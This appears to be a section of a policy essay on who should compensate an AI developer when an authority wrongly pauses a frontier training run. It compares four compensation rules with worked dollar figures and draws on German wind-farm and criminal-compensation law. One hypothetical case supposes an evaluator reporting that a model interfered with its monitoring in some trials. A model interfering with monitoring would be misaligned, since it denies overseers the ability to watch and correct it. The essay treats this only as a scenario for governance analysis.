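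Under Rule C, payment depends on fault. The requester pays if it acted in bad faith, which is roughly what the arms control treaties penalise. The regime pays if its order was unreasonable on the evidence it had, which is close to the British test for detaining ships. If neither was at fault, the developer bears the loss.

Under Rule D, developers pay a levy into a pool, much as oil companies finance the IOPC Funds. The pool pays 75 per cent of the net loss from the eleventh day of an unconfirmed pause onward, if the developer has handed over everything the reviewers asked for. If the requester acted in bad faith, the pool recovers its payment from the requester. In the standard example, the first ten days account for $24 million of the $72 million loss, so the pool pays 75 per cent of the remaining $48 million, or $36 million.

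Germany uses similar terms for offshore wind farms. If a farm's connection to the grid fails, its owner can claim compensation without proving fault, according to slides from the German offshore wind association, BWO (2025). In a claim published by Gesetze Bayern, the Bavarian state's legal database, the owner deducted ten days as its own share of the loss and asked for 90 per cent of the electricity price for the rest. The scheme shows which details people dispute once a waiting period exists, but it offers no evidence about alarms because nobody suspects a wind farm of being dangerous.

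### The four cases

In every case the authority halts a run for 30 days, the developer's net loss is $72 million and the reviewers find no danger.

In the first case, a rival laboratory invents test logs. In the second, an outside evaluator checks its software and accurately reports that a model interfered with its monitoring in three of forty trials, but turns out to be wrong about the cause. The third case starts with the same careful report, but the developer has logs that would clear its model within three days and withholds them until day 27. In the fourth, officials order the pause after ignoring the developer's proof that the evaluator's test misfired.

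| Case | Rule A: no compensation | Rule B: requester always pays | Rule C: payment for fault | Rule D: pool pays part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's baseless report | Developer bears $72 million | Rival pays $72 million | Rival pays $72 million | Pool pays $36 million and recovers it from the rival; developer bears $36 million |
| Careful report, not confirmed | Developer bears $72 million | Evaluator pays $72 million | Developer bears $72 million | Pool pays $36 million; developer bears $36 million |
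| Developer withheld logs | Developer bears $72 million | Evaluator pays $72 million | Developer bears $72 million | Developer bears $72 million |
| Authority ignored evidence | Developer bears $72 million | Evaluator pays $72 million | Regime pays $72 million | Pool pays $36 million; developer bears $36 million |

Rules A and B each produce the same result in all four cases because neither depends on anyone's conduct. Rule B is harsher on honest people, since the evaluator pays even when the developer or the authority caused the delay. A tribunal could soften it with the exception Thompson mentioned for a party that hides evidence. The evaluator in the third case would then owe only the $7.2 million for the three days a prompt review would have taken.

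Rule C makes whoever was at fault bear the loss, so a careful developer halted by a carefully prepared report gets nothing. Rule D covers half of that developer's loss without charging the evaluator.

Rule D deters the lying rival less than Rule C does. If the rival gains $20 million from the halt, as in the earlier example, and risks repaying only $36 million, it gives up the scheme only if its chance of being caught is above 56 per cent. Under Rule C, 28 per cent is enough. Letting the developer sue the rival for the uncovered $36 million would remove the difference.

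Rule D also handles the fourth case badly. The levy-payers cover the officials' mistake, and the authority loses nothing by failing to read its post. To fix this, the pool could recover from the authority as well as from dishonest requesters, or the developer could keep a separate claim for official misconduct. German law lets people whom prosecutors have wrongly detained or searched claim both under a special compensation statute and for an official's breach of duty, according to an overview by the Bundestag's research service.

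Drafters would also have to decide how much fault should disqualify a developer from compensation. The same German statute denied compensation to suspects who had brought a measure on themselves deliberately or through gross negligence. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Entschädigung für Strafverfolgungsmaßnahmen* (1976), a bill from the upper house of parliament, proposed extending this exclusion to lesser fault because the existing law had led to unjustified or excessive payments. Either version would deny compensation to a developer that hid its logs, but only the stricter one would deny it to a developer that mislaid them through ordinary disorganisation.

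### Who judges, and how sure they must be

Negotiators would have little to copy from existing AI law. Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in *The Law of Stop* and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully specifies when operation may resume.

In German criminal proceedings, the court that hears the case also decides whether the state owes compensation, according to Bavarian rules on Gesetze Bayern. This avoids a second hearing, because the judges already know the evidence. If a pause regime copied this rule, the authority's own reviewers would decide whether their colleagues had ignored evidence, and the $72 million award in the fourth case could easily fall to zero. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States or China might also try to veto an award. A separate tribunal seems safer. It could accept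 the reviewers' finding about the model and judge only how the requester, the developer and the authority behaved.

That tribunal would need to know what the developer had in its files. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. Such evaluators could testify that a developer withheld logs, but they would be poor witnesses if the developer chose them and could dismiss them.

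The standard of proof matters most under Rule C. Suppose the tribunal thinks it 70 per cent likely that the rival invented its logs. The rival pays $72 million if bad faith need only be more likely than not, but the developer bears the whole loss if bad faith must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Under Rule D the developer receives $36 million either way, and the standard affects only the pool's chance of recovering the money.

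When a review is inconclusive, compensation can depend on who bears the burden of proof. A ruling in Gesetze Bayern's *Energiewirtschaftsrechtliche Entschädigungsansprüche* places that burden on claimants under the wind farm scheme. If a halted developer likewise had to prove that its model was safe, it would receive no compensation after an inconclusive review, even under Rule B.

Reviewers also need a definition of "confirmed". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a scale that the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of safeguard bypasses. It scores how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily someone could discover it. A compensation rule could count a danger as confirmed only if it scored above a published threshold. But all the named companies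 sell or host frontier models, so someone else would ideally set that threshold.

### Counting the days and the dollars

A waiting period can lead to disputes over which days count toward it. If the authority imposed three separate ten-day pauses on the same run, the developer would lose $72 million and receive nothing under Rule D, but it would receive $36 million for a single 30-day pause. Adding up all the days on which the authority halted the run would remove this difference.

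The wind farm cases show a less obvious problem with waiting periods. Under the ruling on the burden of proof, a day counts towards a turbine's waiting period only if the turbine could not feed power into the grid for even a quarter of an hour that day. According to another judgment on Gesetze Bayern, a lower court dismissed a claim because the waiting period had not run out. The developer in the standard example finds other work for its chips 60 per cent of the time. If a lost day meant a day on which the chips did nothing at all, its waiting period might never end. Measuring lost chip-hours instead would avoid punishing the developer for reducing its loss.

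A compensation rule must also define when a pause ends. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in October 2025 that an outage ends when an offshore wind farm's grid connection is technically ready to operate again, according to Omnilex's *Ansprüche des Betreibers eines Offshore-Windparks gegen den Übertragungsnetzbetreiber wegen Unterbrechungen der Netzanbindung* (2025). By analogy, a pause would end when the authority lifted its order. If the developer then needed four days to clear other jobs off its chips and reload the saved model, it would bear the cost of those days, about $9.6 million at the standard daily rate.

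The deadline for a claim should depend on its type. A developer knows its idle hours at once and could reasonably be required to claim compensation for them within months. Evidence that a rival lied when requesting the pause may emerge only when one of the rival's employees leaves, so the deadline for recovering money from a dishonest requester should run from the discovery of the lie.

Which losses a rule covers can change the bill more than any of the factors above. If $1 billion of lost earnings were included, the evaluator in the second case would owe $1.072 billion under Rule B, and the pool would owe $536 million under Rule D, which is more than a year's levies.

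A regime could instead exclude lost earnings but compensate separately for poor communication. The Federal Court of Justice held that the wind farm statute does not rule out claims for damage caused by failures to inform or coordinate, as opposed to the outage itself. In a training pause, that damage could be large. If a firm review date would have let the developer reuse its chips 90 per cent of the time instead of 60, the authority's failure to give one cost the developer $54 million.

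A ceiling on compensation greatly affects long pauses but not short ones. If it were $100 million, the requester would reach it on day 42 under Rule B. The pool would reach it on day 66 under Rule D, because it pays only $1.8 million a day and starts later. The developer would then bear the full cost of each further day, just when it most needed the authority to hurry. The regime could require different officials to make a fresh decision before a pause passed that point.

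### When a pause ends by agreement

The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 ended in a settlement. In its account of the settlement, Anthropic confirmed that Amazon researchers wrote the report behind the order. Until then, the evidence for their authorship was largely one commentator's word. Before the government lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

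Of the four rules, only Rule A gives a clear answer for that outcome. Under Rule B, Amazon would owe either the whole loss or nothing, depending on whether the review had to confirm the feared danger or only the reported fact. Under Rule C, Anthropic would have to show that an order sent without specific details was unreasonable. Under Rule D, only eight days would fall after the waiting period, and somebody would have to decide whether the new filter was a necessary repair or a voluntary addition. The government also restored access in stages, letting some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it removed the controls. Perez observes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of conditional reopening.

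If a settlement cancelled compensation, developers with safe models would have a reason not to settle. Suppose that under Rule D the authority offers on day 20 to lift the pause if the developer adds a safeguard. By then the developer has lost $48 million and the pool owes it $18 million. If it settles and forfeits the payment, it bears the full $48 million. If it waits ten more days and the reviewers clear it, it bears only $36 million. A developer sure of its model would therefore stay paused. If it could settle and keep the $18 million, it would bear $30 million and accept the offer.

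Paying every developer that settles would reward some whose models really needed repair. The German statute on criminal measures, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, is more flexible. It covers provisional bans on practising an occupation, among other measures. If a court or prosecutor uses a discretionary power to drop the case, the state may pay compensation as far as that is fair in the circumstances. A pause tribunal could have the same discretion, but developers could not then predict their payment. Under Rule B, the requester should also have to consent to any settlement that makes it pay the compensation. Otherwise the developer and the authority could settle at the requester's expense.

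### Remedies other than money

A regime short of money could offer a wrongly halted developer a remedy other than cash. No regime has tried such a remedy on a training run, so there is no direct evidence of its effects.

Priority in review would put the developer's next run at the front of the queue. A guaranteed date would be valuable under the book's draft treaty, which lets the agency extend its reviews without limit. Cutting 20 days from the wait would be worth up to $48 million at the standard daily rate, and less if the developer had planned for the delay. The safety risk depends on what the priority includes. Moving the developer up the queue but keeping the same tests would delay other developers but add no risk unless the reviewers rush. The draft also lets the agency's Executive Council, by a two-thirds vote, grant some activities a presumption of approval. Granting that to a developer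 as compensation would be riskier, because wrongly pausing one model is no evidence that the next is safe.

A published clearance is cheaper. It would help most if the pause had frightened customers or investors, and it would carry more weight than the company's own statement. In June, the public learned from Anthropic, not from the government, that official testers considered Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong. The draft treaty forbids the agency to share information about a reported run unless the run breaks the treaty, so the treaty would need an exception for clearances. The main danger is that readers would take the notice as a certificate of safety, when the reviewers had only looked for one suspected problem and not found it. The notice should name the problem and the tests, without enough detail to help another developer cheat on them.

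An extra computing allowance would let the developer train a larger model than the limits permit, and it poses the greatest safety risk of the four. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) models an agreement in which a general rule raises the limit only once a certain condition is met, whereas a compensatory allowance would raise it for one company because officials had made a mistake about that company. The consequences could also outlast the training run. In the regime described by *The Closing Window* (2026), if anyone created a catastrophically dangerous model, states would have to monitor how people ran AI models as well as how they trained them. An allowance for more runs below the limit would be safer, but it would have no value in a regime that does not ration such runs.

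A matching delay would make rivals wait as long as the halted developer did. It addresses the lost lead, which is hard to compensate with money, and it slows frontier AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to learn from or steal. A matching delay resembles "Coordinated Pausing", a 2023 proposal listed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), under which other developers pause related work when one company's model fails a safety test.

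The cost falls on companies that did nothing wrong. If four rivals each lost $72 million, the regime would impose $288 million of losses to make up for one loss of $72 million. It might also overcorrect, since Gan's model gives a rough estimate that the developer would regain half of its lost ground in about five months anyway. The greater danger is that laboratories would be discouraged from reporting. A laboratory that thought a competitor's model 20 per cent likely to be dangerous would face an 80 per cent chance of being halted itself if it reported, a penalty much like Rule B's. Delaying only a rival that had lied would avoid this, but the delay would then be a punishment and would do nothing for a developer halted by an honest mistake.
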